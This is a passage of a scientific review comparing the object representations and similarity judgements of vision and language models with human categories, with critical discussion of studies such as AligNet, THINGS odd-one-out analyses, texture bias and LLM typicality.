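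The gap also depends on the measure. Koepke and colleagues found that, with detailed captions, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models under CKA, but only 51–58% under RSA.

### Uncertainty from items and people

A dissimilarity matrix for 100 items has 4,950 values, which are not independent because each item appears in 99 of them. If one item is an unusually dark photograph of a dog, all 99 of its distances may shift together. An ordinary significance test is far too lenient because it treats the values as independent, so even a correlation of 0.03 would count as significant. Researchers should therefore shuffle or resample whole items, moving each row together with its column.

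Shuffling tests whether there is any relation. To estimate how much a score might change in a new study, researchers use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a sample from the data, with replacement and of the same size as the original, and recompute the score each time. Resampling the people shows how much the score depends on who took part, and resampling the items shows how much it depends on which items the researchers chose. Researchers need to do both to support a claim about how a model represents objects in general. When the bootstrap draws an item twice, the distance between the two copies is zero in both matrices, which would inflate the score, so researchers drop those pairs.

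Heiko Schütt and colleagues worked out in 2023 how to combine the two. Resampling people and items at the same time overstates the uncertainty, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose that people contribute a variance of a, items b and noise c. Resampling only people gives about a + c, only items b + c, and both together a + b + 3c. The correct total is

2[(a + c) + (b + c)] − (a + b + 3c) = a + b + c

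so researchers can recover it by running all three versions.

### Comparing two models

To show that one model is closer to people than another, researchers need to test the difference between their scores. It is not enough that one score is significantly above zero and the other is not. Suppose model A scores 0.42 and model B scores 0.18, each with a standard error of 0.10. At the usual 5% level, A's score is significantly above zero and B's is not. But if the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.24 has a standard error of 0.14, so it is not significant at that level.

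The errors are usually correlated, because both models are compared on the same items and with the same people. An unusual set of items may raise or lower both scores. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.06, and A's lead is convincing. Researchers should therefore compute both scores on every bootstrap sample, subtract one from the other, and look at the spread of the differences. With many models, they should also correct for the number of comparisons, since 20 models form 190 pairs.

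### What to report

- the number of items and people, and any grouping among the items
- the exact measure, including whether CKA is debiased, and the preprocessing
- the layers compared, how the researchers chose them, and the scores at the other layers
- the raw score, the null baseline and the method of shuffling
- the score of an untrained copy of the model, and the noise ceiling or a comparable upper reference
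- an interval that reflects the sampling of both items and people
- for any claim that one model is closer than another, an interval for the difference

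## Vision models compared with human categories

Vision models can take the same odd-one-out test as the THINGS participants. The model computes a vector for each of three photographs, finds the most similar pair, and picks the remaining photograph as the odd one out. Random guessing matches a third of the human choices, and the noise ceiling is about 67%.

The models differ in size, design and training data. A supervised classifier learns from photographs with category labels. A self-supervised model learns from photographs alone, for example by recognising that two crops come from the same picture. An image–text model, such as CLIP, learns from photographs with captions.

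*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared many vision models with human similarity judgements. The training data and the objective (what the training rewards) affected agreement much more than the model's size or architecture did. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe much of the later work in similar terms. If that is right, making a network larger is unlikely to give it human categories, and researchers need to change what it learns.

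### How AligNet works

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) adds human judgements to the training of vision models to bring their representations closer to people's. The method, AligNet, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Human judgements are too expensive to collect for millions of pictures, so most of them come from a model that imitates human judgements.

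The first step is to fit this model, called the teacher. According to The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable*, it is a version of SigLIP, an image–text model. The researchers fitted a linear transformation of its vectors so that its choices and uncertainty resembled those of people on THINGS. The teacher then matched 61.7% of human choices in the test data, against a ceiling of 66.67%.

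In the second step, the teacher generates new judgements. The researchers use its vectors to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into clusters. They then use the clusters to draw triplets in which two pictures tend to be more closely related than the third. For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability to each of the three possible pairs instead of naming one odd item.

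The third step is distillation, in which another model, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. The divergence is zero when they agree on all three pairs.

Suppose the pictures show a dog, a lizard and a fern. The teacher gives 0.7 to dog–lizard, 0.2 to lizard–fern and 0.1 to dog–fern. One student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for a divergence of 0.18. Another gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, for a divergence of 0.25. A label that only marked the fern as the odd one out would penalise both equally, since both give dog–lizard 0.4. A student also learns from the probabilities that a fern is more like a lizard than like a dog.

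### Which distinctions improved

All the students moved closer to people on THINGS, with scores rising by 21% to 74% relative to their original values. They also improved on rating and spatial arrangement tasks that other researchers had collected. One rank correlation rose more than fourteenfold, but a rise from 0.03 to 0.43 is enough to produce that figure, so multiples of a number near zero aren't a good guide to how human-like the result is.

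A new dataset called Levels is more informative. The researchers collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of abstraction. Coarse triplets contain things from broadly different categories, such as a dog, a fern and a bus. Fine triplets stay within one category, such as three breeds of dog. Class-boundary triplets test whether a model can tell where one category stops and another begins. (The examples here are only illustrations.)

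| Level | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that ordinary vision models capture local similarities, such as those among dog breeds, better than global relations between unlike things. The scores for one of their classifiers, ViT-B, clearly support this. Its coarse score of 36.1% is only a tenth of the way from chance to human agreement, while its fine score of 46.0% is about two fifths of the way.

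But the same calculation puts DINOv2, a self-supervised model, 84% of the way at the coarse level and 75% at the fine level. Most other models also fell well short of people on fine triplets. The models were reliably good only at class boundaries, which is close to what classifiers learn in training. "Fine before coarse" therefore fairly describes some models, but not vision models in general.

After AligNet, every model scored above the level of human agreement on coarse triplets. The "correct" answer is the majority's choice, and a model can predict the majority more often than one participant agrees with another. The scores therefore don't mean that the models judge similarity better than people do.

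The gains were smallest where the models were already good. DINOv1, an older self-supervised model, scored 62.9% on fine triplets before and after. The best classifier, ViT-L, fell from 93.7% to 93.2% at class boundaries.

The large coarse gain is also expected from the teacher's training data, because the random THINGS triplets contain little information about fine distinctions. Adding human choices between objects in the same category might raise the fine scores further.

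After AligNet, the students also tended to be more uncertain about the coarse triplets that people took longer to judge. A model's uncertainty is high if it represents all three pairs in a triplet as about equally similar, and low if one pair stands out. Before AligNet, this uncertainty had almost no relation to people's response times, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.18. Afterwards the correlations were 0.48 to 0.51, although the training as described did not use response times.

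After AligNet, the models' representations of pictures from the same everyday category tended to move closer together, and those of pictures from different broad categories moved apart. The original ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background, but after AligNet it placed them near other animals.

Adding language to a model was not enough to match the AligNet models on Levels. Two versions of Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, scored well below them, and about the same as or slightly higher than the better ordinary vision models. Models trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to reflect what people encounter, did badly.

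### Whether the closer match is useful

Earlier evidence on usefulness was mixed and mostly correlational. AligNet provides better evidence because it makes one model more human-like and compares the result with the original.

Muttenthaler and colleagues first tested learning from a single labelled picture per category, on ten collections that included birds, flowers and scenes. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, and DINOv2's accuracy on one collection of pets rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. The gains may have come from correcting errors such as placing lizards near plants, which would make a model generalise badly if its one example of "animal" were a lizard.

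They also used BREEDS, a set of four tests that take their training and testing pictures from different subgroups of the same category. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and have to recognise others. All the models improved on all four tests. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

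These results are good evidence that the procedure is useful, but they don't yet show that human likeness is the reason. The teacher is a strong image–text model, and a student could gain from what the teacher had learned from captions. Comparing students before and after AligNet cannot separate this effect from that of the human judgements. Separating them requires a second student that learns from the same teacher without the adjustment to human choices. Eight of the 40 one-picture tests also showed no gain.

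Demircan and colleagues tested usefulness differently, with the learning task that used cartoon dinosaurs. They gave features from many pretrained models to simple learners and measured how well each learner's choices predicted people's choices as both worked out the hidden rule. Models trained on pictures with text were among the best predictors, and larger training datasets helped. But models that other researchers had adjusted towards human similarity judgements were not consistently better than the originals.

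This is compatible with the AligNet results because the tasks differ. AligNet measures whether a model gets the right answer from a few examples, while the dinosaur task measures whether it makes the same choices as people, including their mistakes. The adjusted models in the dinosaur task also came from earlier methods. Still, the result suggests that closer agreement on similarity judgements may not carry over to how people use their categories.

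According to The Decoder, the AligNet researchers caution that human judgements contain cultural and personal biases, so a perfect match with them is not the aim.

### What a model's choices are based on

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind a network's choices by giving it the same odd-one-out task as human participants. The network was VGG-16, a 2014 classifier that neuroscientists often use. They collected 20 million of its choices among 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, then fitted a successor of SPoSE to those choices and to the human ones.

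The fits produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, but two systems can have the same number of dimensions that mean different things. Two experts therefore looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether they shared a meaning, such as food, or an appearance, such as being round or green. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while a much larger share of the network's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. The same was true of four other networks.

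Some of the network's dimensions represented simple shapes, including roundness, boxiness and tubes. Many dimensions also looked sensible to people who saw the top-scoring pictures. The researchers then generated new pictures to score as high as possible on a given dimension, and these mostly fitted the names people had given it. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed substantial differences, and the network's dimensions were less consistent than their names suggested. For example, the top pictures for a dimension may all be animals even if its middle range includes things that no person would call an animal.

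The study used only two expert raters and an old network, VGG-16. A separate text-based analysis showed a similar pattern, so the visual bias is probably not just a result of the raters' personal judgments.

### Matching objects without being told which is which

Most scores compare a model's representation of an object, such as a dog, with people's representation of the same object. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) removed the labels and tested whether the objects could be matched using only the distances between them. They did this because a coarse split between groups of objects can account for most of a high score in representational similarity analysis (RSA).

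Suppose that for people the distance between robin and penguin is 3, between robin and mug 9, and between penguin and mug 8. A model has three unlabelled points. X and Z are 3 apart, Y and Z are 9 apart, and X and Y are 8 apart. The distances match only if Z is the robin, X is the penguin and Y is the mug. If the model had instead put both birds 9 from the mug, we could still identify the mug, but swapping the robin and penguin would fit equally well.

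The method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, finds the assignment Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D holds the human distances, D′ the model's distances, and Γᵢₖ how much of human object i goes to model object k. Every pair of objects should land on a pair that is about equally far apart. Nobody can try every assignment of 1,854 objects, so Takahashi and colleagues ran 500 searches from random starts. They counted how often an object found its own counterpart, and how often it found something in the right one of 20 broad categories, such as "animal" or "tool".

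The study tested five to eight models for each kind of training. CLIP models did best, with about 20% of objects matched to their exact counterparts. A random assignment would get about one object right, and the best of 500 random assignments would get about five (0.3%). CLIP models and supervised classifiers also did well on the broad categories. Self-supervised models were at chance on exact objects and above chance on categories, though below the other two groups. Their representations of objects still formed clusters that resembled the human categories.

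This seems to conflict with AligNet, where a self-supervised model was the best of the original models on fine triplets, mainly because "fine" means different things in the two tests. In Levels, a model has to pick the odd one out of three similar things. In the matching test, it has to identify a single object among 1,854 from its distances to all the rest, so an error in how whole categories are arranged can ruin the match for every object within them. "Coarse" also has different meanings. A model that puts animals in one cluster and tools in another can get a category match even if its distances don't reflect whether people find animals more like plants or like tools, which is the kind of judgment a coarse triplet tests. The self-supervised models also differed, with methods such as SimCLR and SwAV in the matching study and DINO in Levels.

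Takahashi and colleagues take their results as evidence that language helps a system acquire precise object representations. That is plausible, but publicly available CLIP models also tend to be trained on far more pictures than the other models, so a difference between the groups could come from either the language or the number of pictures.

### Dimensions that many models share

Mahner and colleagues studied 162 vision models to find out which of a model's properties recur in other models, and whether those are the human-like ones. The models include convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns across a picture, and Transformers, which divide the picture into patches and relate them to one another. For each model, they calculated the similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs at the layer before the output. They then found 50 non-negative dimensions whose dot products best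 reproduced those similarities.

Each dimension is a list of scores for the same photographs, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. For every two models, the study paired their dimensions one to one and measured each pair's agreement by the squared cosine between the two lists. A dimension's universality is its average agreement across the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on one model agree at about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reaches only 64% of this practical ceiling.

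Human raters then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions by looking at the pictures that scored highest on each. They could identify no shared meaning or look in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared meaning, with or without a shared look.

This is more consistent with the VGG-16 results than it first appears, because that study described all of a network's dimensions, while this one sorted them by how many other models have them. A network can have many visual and hard-to-name dimensions and still share its meaningful ones with other models. Removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing one unique to that model, so the shared dimensions are not the main part of a model.

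Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%. The difference is statistically reliable, but even the more universal half covers only about a quarter of the distance from chance to the noise ceiling, far less than AligNet's teacher. Universality rose in eight of nine models after they were adjusted towards human judgements with AligNet's method or a related one.

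Mahner and colleagues conclude that none of architecture, objective, training data, size or accuracy accounts for universality. The evidence against size and accuracy is strong, since both correlations were close to zero (0.08 and −0.04). The evidence against the objective is weaker. Among 23 networks of identical design that learned different visual tasks from the same pictures, the type of task explained an estimated 60% of the variation, with object and scene classification producing the most universal dimensions. A comparison of three objectives, including CLIP's, found no significant difference, but the estimated effect was 38%, and a comparison of only nine models could easily miss a real effect.

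This result therefore conflicts less with the 2022 finding than the two summaries suggest. The objective may well matter for both outcomes, and both studies found that size had little effect.

### The same grouping on different grounds

None of the scores above can show whether a model groups cats with dogs by fur or by body shape, because the two occur together in ordinary photographs. Texture and colour alone may be enough for a good deal of categorisation, especially into coarse categories. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, people saw pictures that kept only an image's simplest texture statistics. They could still categorise some of these pictures above chance, and did better with coarse categories than with fine ones, with natural objects than with artificial ones, and in colour than in grey. A model could therefore score highly on coarse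 categories while representing little about shape.

Researchers can test this with pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cup filled with the pattern of a zebra. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports such a test with five leading networks. When the pictures showed only an outer contour, without shading, the networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People who had to classify by shape were right in 87% of trials, and people who had to classify by texture were right in 56%. The tests were not identical, because researchers can't instruct an image classifier to attend to shape. Even so, people's shape score was higher than the networks' two scores combined, which suggests that the networks have trouble with shape more than they prefer texture.

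cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes a larger study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues that supports this. The study compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were black silhouettes, some were patches of texture such as fur, and some repeated a small object until it filled the picture, which kept the object's details but destroyed its overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes across all the conditions, and all of them did worse than people on silhouettes. Another experiment used outlines of animals and objects filled with small crosses. People still recognised a cat, but most networks labelled it as something like a crossword, a window grille or chain mail.

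Networks trained on pictures and text were more human-like on the whole, but lost this advantage when the overall form was disrupted or was the only cue. This qualifies CLIP's good results in the matching study, which used unaltered photographs. Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) quotes Biyu He's conclusion that current models are not nearly as human-like as people often assume.

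Texture may also explain why networks predict brain activity in human visual processing. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues that it does, starting from the fact that networks which recognise objects more accurately do not reliably predict brain responses better. If the match came from a shared way of recognising objects, one would expect accuracy and brain prediction to improve together.

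In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The 200 THINGS photographs came in three versions: the original, the object without its background, and a synthetic texture with no recognisable object. The researchers then used the dissimilarity matrices of five network designs to predict those of the brain recordings, and tested the predictions on held-out people and pictures.

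All five designs predicted brain activity best when people were looking at the textures. When people looked at the original pictures, the networks' responses to those pictures predicted the recordings only slightly better than the networks' responses to the textures did. So most of what the networks captured in these recordings was available without any object in the picture. The evidence is limited because scalp electrodes give a blurred view of the brain, the participants didn't have to categorise anything, and another network, VGG-19, generated the textures, which might favour similar networks.

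Networks match the brain through texture but fail to match people on silhouettes because the tasks differ. Loke and colleagues cite work showing that human visual cortex itself represents objects in a partly texture-like way. People can evidently still recognize a cat made of crosses, perhaps through later processing that a brief passive glance doesn't reveal. Agreement with early or passive brain responses therefore doesn't show that a network agrees with what people say an object is.

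Networks also differ from one another in how they treat texture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) used an odd-one-out task with textures and found that three Transformers, CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, were closer to people than VGG-19, a convolutional network, was. The paper suggests that Transformers could be useful models of human texture perception. But the four models also differ in training data and objective, so the study can't show that architecture is the reason.

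Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026) describes work by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, who tested not only whether networks predict brain responses, as is usual, but also the reverse. They recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, using 1,320 images of ten objects. The networks predicted the monkeys' responses reasonably well, but the monkeys' responses did not predict much of the networks' internal activity. Each monkey's responses predicted the other's, so the imbalance is unlikely to be a fault of the method. Increasing a network's capacity made its activity harder to predict from the monkeys' responses.

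This agrees with the finding that much of a vision model's similarity structure is specific to that model. The parts of the networks that best matched the monkeys' responses also better predicted how monkeys and 80 human participants performed on the same images. Similarly, the universal dimensions better predicted human odd-one-out choices.

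## Language models compared with human categories

Researchers can compare a language model with people in two ways. They can give the model the same task as people, worded as a prompt, and record its answers, which are its stated judgements. They can also measure the distances between its hidden states, the activation vectors inside the model, for different words or sentences. The two methods can give different results. For example, a model might answer that a penguin is more like a robin than like a trout, even if its vector for "penguin" is closer to the one for "trout".

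### How far answers and hidden states agree

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured the agreement within eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given one noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Across 313 such trials, each noun appeared with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model was given a noun and produced five words in response, 126 times for each noun. The two tasks together took more than 17.5 million trials.

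This method treats two nouns as similar if the model gives the same answers to both. For example, pairing both "violin" and "cello" with "orchestra" raises their similarity. The researchers gave less weight to answers that were common for every noun, calculated the similarity of each pair of nouns, and correlated the results with the similarities of the hidden states.

| Compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
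|---|---|
| hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| the model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| the model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that a model's forced choices account for about 18% of the variation in its hidden-state similarities. The other models' hidden states predicted those similarities much better. The correlations are averages over all layers and four ways of presenting the noun, so they were higher in the best layers. The answers added little information specific to the model. When the researchers predicted similarities for unseen nouns from the word vectors and the other models' hidden states, adding both kinds of answer raised the share of variance explained only from 0.569 to 0.587.

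The low score for free association may be due to the method. The model can answer with any word, so two nouns often share few answers, and their measured similarity is then mostly noise. Stated judgements in general also call for caution, because the arrangement researchers recover depends on the question they ask.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, had already found this with an earlier generation of models. They estimated the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from three human tasks: listing features, choosing which of two words was more like a third, and rating pairs. The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other data from people in the United States. Even so, the arrangement of items based on the feature lists accounted for 96% of the variation in the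 arrangement based on word choices and 84% of the variation in the arrangement based on ratings. The arrangements based on word choices and ratings shared 72% of their variation.

The researchers gave all three tasks to GPT-3 and the two similarity tasks to two versions of FLAN, an open model. On each task, the models' arrangements were fairly close to the human ones, but each model's arrangements agreed less across tasks than the human ones did. The gap between reptiles and tools dominated the human arrangements, and any sensible task would reveal it, so the human agreement is less impressive than it looks. But the models could have found the same easy distinction, so their lower agreement is still informative about models of that period.

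### Recovering the classic categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of hidden states with human categories. The team digitised three classic psychological datasets with 1,049 items in total.

| Human study | Items | Categories | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch, 1973 | 48 | 8 | typicality |
| Rosch, 1975 | 552 | 10 | typicality |
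| McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 | 449 | 18 | typicality and certainty of membership |

The comparison covered more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were decoders, such as Llama and Qwen, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Some were encoders, such as BERT, which process the whole text at once. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, served as baselines.

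The researchers took two kinds of vector from each language model. The static vector comes from the input layer, before the model has processed anything. The contextual vectors come from every later layer, after the model has read a sentence such as "This is a robin." When a model split a word into several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' vectors.

They then grouped the items with k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with K centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats this until nothing changes. K was the number of human categories. The score for the match between the two groupings is adjusted mutual information,

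AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

where I is the information that the two groupings share, E is the amount that random groupings of the same sizes would share, and H is the average of the two groupings' entropies, which is what they would share if they were identical. A chance match scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

All the models scored above chance, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, however, larger models scored higher, probably because the smaller ones were trained on too little text in those languages.

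Reporting each model's best layer tends to inflate these scores, but Word2Vec and GloVe have only one layer, and according to the paper they came close to the best layers of modern models. This makes the main finding more believable. Words for birds occur in similar sentences, as do words for furniture, and that seems to be enough to recover much of the division between the two categories.

The evidence about static vectors is less clear. The paper's text gives their average AMI as about 0.45, but its detailed list has no static score above 0.29, and the largest Llama and Qwen models score close to zero. The list also gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative, so some of its columns may be mislabelled. These inconsistencies make it unwise to rely on the claim that the categories are already present in the input layer.

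### Typicality within a category

A model can put robins and penguins in the same cluster without representing a robin as the better example of a bird. Shani and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlating the results with people's typicality ratings. These are some of the correlations for static vectors:

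| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The first column is the least reliable, because with 48 items a correlation can easily be off by 0.15. But the ranking is much the same in the other two columns, with the large decoders well below a simple method from 2013. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their inner structure.

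The choice of vectors favours this conclusion. In a decoder, the input layer is a lookup table with one vector for each token, and the layers above it combine and interpret the tokens. Llama splits the average item into 2.19 tokens, so the static vector for many words is an average of the vectors for their fragments. Shani and colleagues report that the number of tokens didn't correlate with the results, so splitting is not the whole explanation. Even so, the lookup table is an odd place to look for what a 70-billion-parameter model represents about birds. Word2Vec, by contrast, consists only of such a table, so everything it has learned about birds must be there.

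The paper also tests contextual vectors, but only at the layer with the highest AMI, where the correlations are mostly weaker. CLIP's drop to 0.13, 0.06 and 0.15, and BERT's to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. The paper interprets this as a general trade-off in which the layers that best separate categories are worst at preserving typicality. The Phi models are an exception on two of the three datasets. In Phi 2, for example, the correlations with Rosch's two sets of ratings rose from −0.06 and 0.04 to 0.33 and 0.14. A layer chosen because it separates birds from furniture may be bad at separating robins from penguins, but the paper doesn't report the typicality correlations at the other layers.

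It is also unclear which similarity the paper measured. The text describes the similarity between an item and the name of its category, while the caption to the results describes the similarity between an item and the centre of its cluster. These measures can differ because a category name such as "bird" has uses of its own, so its vector need not be close to the average of the vectors for particular birds.

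There is therefore good evidence that typicality is weak in these particular readouts and that encoders do better than decoders on them. It is much less certain that the models lack typicality altogether. The paper's suggestion that understanding and generating language may require different architectures goes even further beyond the evidence. A follow-up with similar training data also favoured the encoder side, but T5 was the only model family on that side.

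### The trade-off between compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues explain their results with information theory. A category saves effort by treating different things alike, and it loses detail for the same reason. They score a grouping of N items by

L = I(X; C) + βD

I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

D = (1/N) Σ ‖x − m‖²

The first term, complexity, is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. The size of each group is n. For eight items, complexity is 0 bits if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each has its own group. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector x and the centre m of its group. The weight β was 1. A lower L means a better balance between low complexity and low distortion.

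Every model's clusters had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning and allow more flexible reasoning.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison nearly guarantees the result. People supply no vectors, so researchers can only measure the distortion of a human category with a model's vectors. K-means looks for the grouping with the lowest distortion for a given number of groups, so its grouping would have lower distortion than almost any other grouping of the same vectors, whether people or another model had made it.

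Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 4, the trout at 5 and the shark at 9. People group the robin with the penguin and the trout with the shark.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin and penguin; trout and shark | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| robin; penguin, trout and shark | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |

The second grouping puts the penguin among the fish and gets the better score. This example shows that the complexity term can also count against the human categories. For a fixed number of groups, complexity is highest when the groups are equal in size. If Rosch's ten categories from 1975 are about equally large, their complexity is close to the maximum for ten groups, which is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Any less even division into ten groups would then score better on this term.

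A β of 1 also means something different in each model unless the vectors have the same scale, because doubling the length of every vector quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged.

It is also doubtful whether the human categories represent how people compress. Psychologists chose the categories and the items, and participants rated how well each item fitted but were not asked to divide the 552 items into ten groups. A fairer test would build vectors from human similarity judgements, cluster those with k-means as well, and compare the two systems at the same scale. Until someone does this, L describes how well a grouping suits a particular set of vectors and is not evidence that people and language models pursue different goals.

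Shani and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B, an open model, through 57 checkpoints. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then rose slowly. The layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd during training. These results don't depend on L and suggest that a model learns the broad categories early.

### Odd-one-out choices by language models

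Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied stated judgements on a much larger scale in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models for the 1,854 THINGS objects, about as many choices as the human dataset contains. Ramidi and Scharp identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which handles text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures.

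Du and colleagues then used SPoSE, the method that converts triplet choices into dimensions, and obtained 66 dimensions for the models. Hebart and colleagues had found the same number for people. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the human dimensions, including "food-related", "plant-related", "tubular" and "feminine (stereotypical)". The models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were similarly easy to name. They also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. According to Xinhua (2025), multimodal models made choices closer to people's than the other models did.

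The names and the brain data are better evidence of similarity than the equal number of dimensions. Du and colleagues claim only that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are "not identical".

SPoSE used only the models' answers, so its 66 dimensions summarise the models' choices and may not correspond to anything in their activations. Schiekiera and colleagues' results suggest that choices among fixed options carry some information about hidden states, but far from all of it. Language models also learn from vast amounts of text in which people compare and classify things, and this text may include published human similarity data. A model could therefore give the answers that people would give without representing the objects as people do.

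Both models are also long out of date. The study shows that models of that generation could give human-like answers about everyday objects, but it can't show how closely current models' answers match people's. Newer models may not match more closely, because post-training can change how a model answers such questions.

### Features that people learn through the senses

What people know about lemons includes facts they often write down, for example that a lemon is a fruit and goes with fish. It also includes how a lemon smells and how it feels to squeeze one. Psychologists call these last features sensorimotor because people learn them through perception and movement.

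Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. The human data included the Glasgow Norms, which are word ratings from 829 people. They reported that models without grounding, which learn from text alone and not from sensory experience, recovered the features that don't depend on the senses or movement but not those that do.

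Unlike the tests above, this one rates each feature separately, which can expose errors that a similarity score hides. A similarity score combines all the properties of an object, so a model could do well overall by getting the uses and kinds of things right, even if it got their smell and feel wrong. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a related result for LLaMA3-70B. It used the model's representations of concepts to predict people's similarity judgements, categories and ratings along particular scales, and found that the representations diverged from human judgements on some visually grounded dimensions.

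The obvious explanation is that the models have no senses, but text may also contain less about these features because people rarely write down what everyone can see or feel. In that case, more text, or text written for the purpose, might close part of the gap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs of models that differ only in whether they have learned from pictures. Du and colleagues found that multimodal models chose more like people, but ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision differ in too many other ways for this finding to show which explanation is right.

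Missing sensory features could also contribute to weak typicality. Shani and colleagues suggest that people find a robin typical partly because of its size, its song and the way it flies. If a model represents these features poorly, it has less to base typicality on. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

People also sort events into categories. Cooling a drink with ice is commonplace, cooling it with snow is unlikely, cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday is nonsense. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for these four categories in the hidden states of open models including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. They presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

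Their method looks for a direction in the space of activations rather than comparing distances. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in plausibility, subtracted the vector for one from the vector for the other, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ is the hidden state at the final full stop of, for example, the unlikely sentence, and r₋ is the same for its impossible partner. To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with v and checked which was larger. They did this separately for each pair of categories and used held-out examples to choose the layer.

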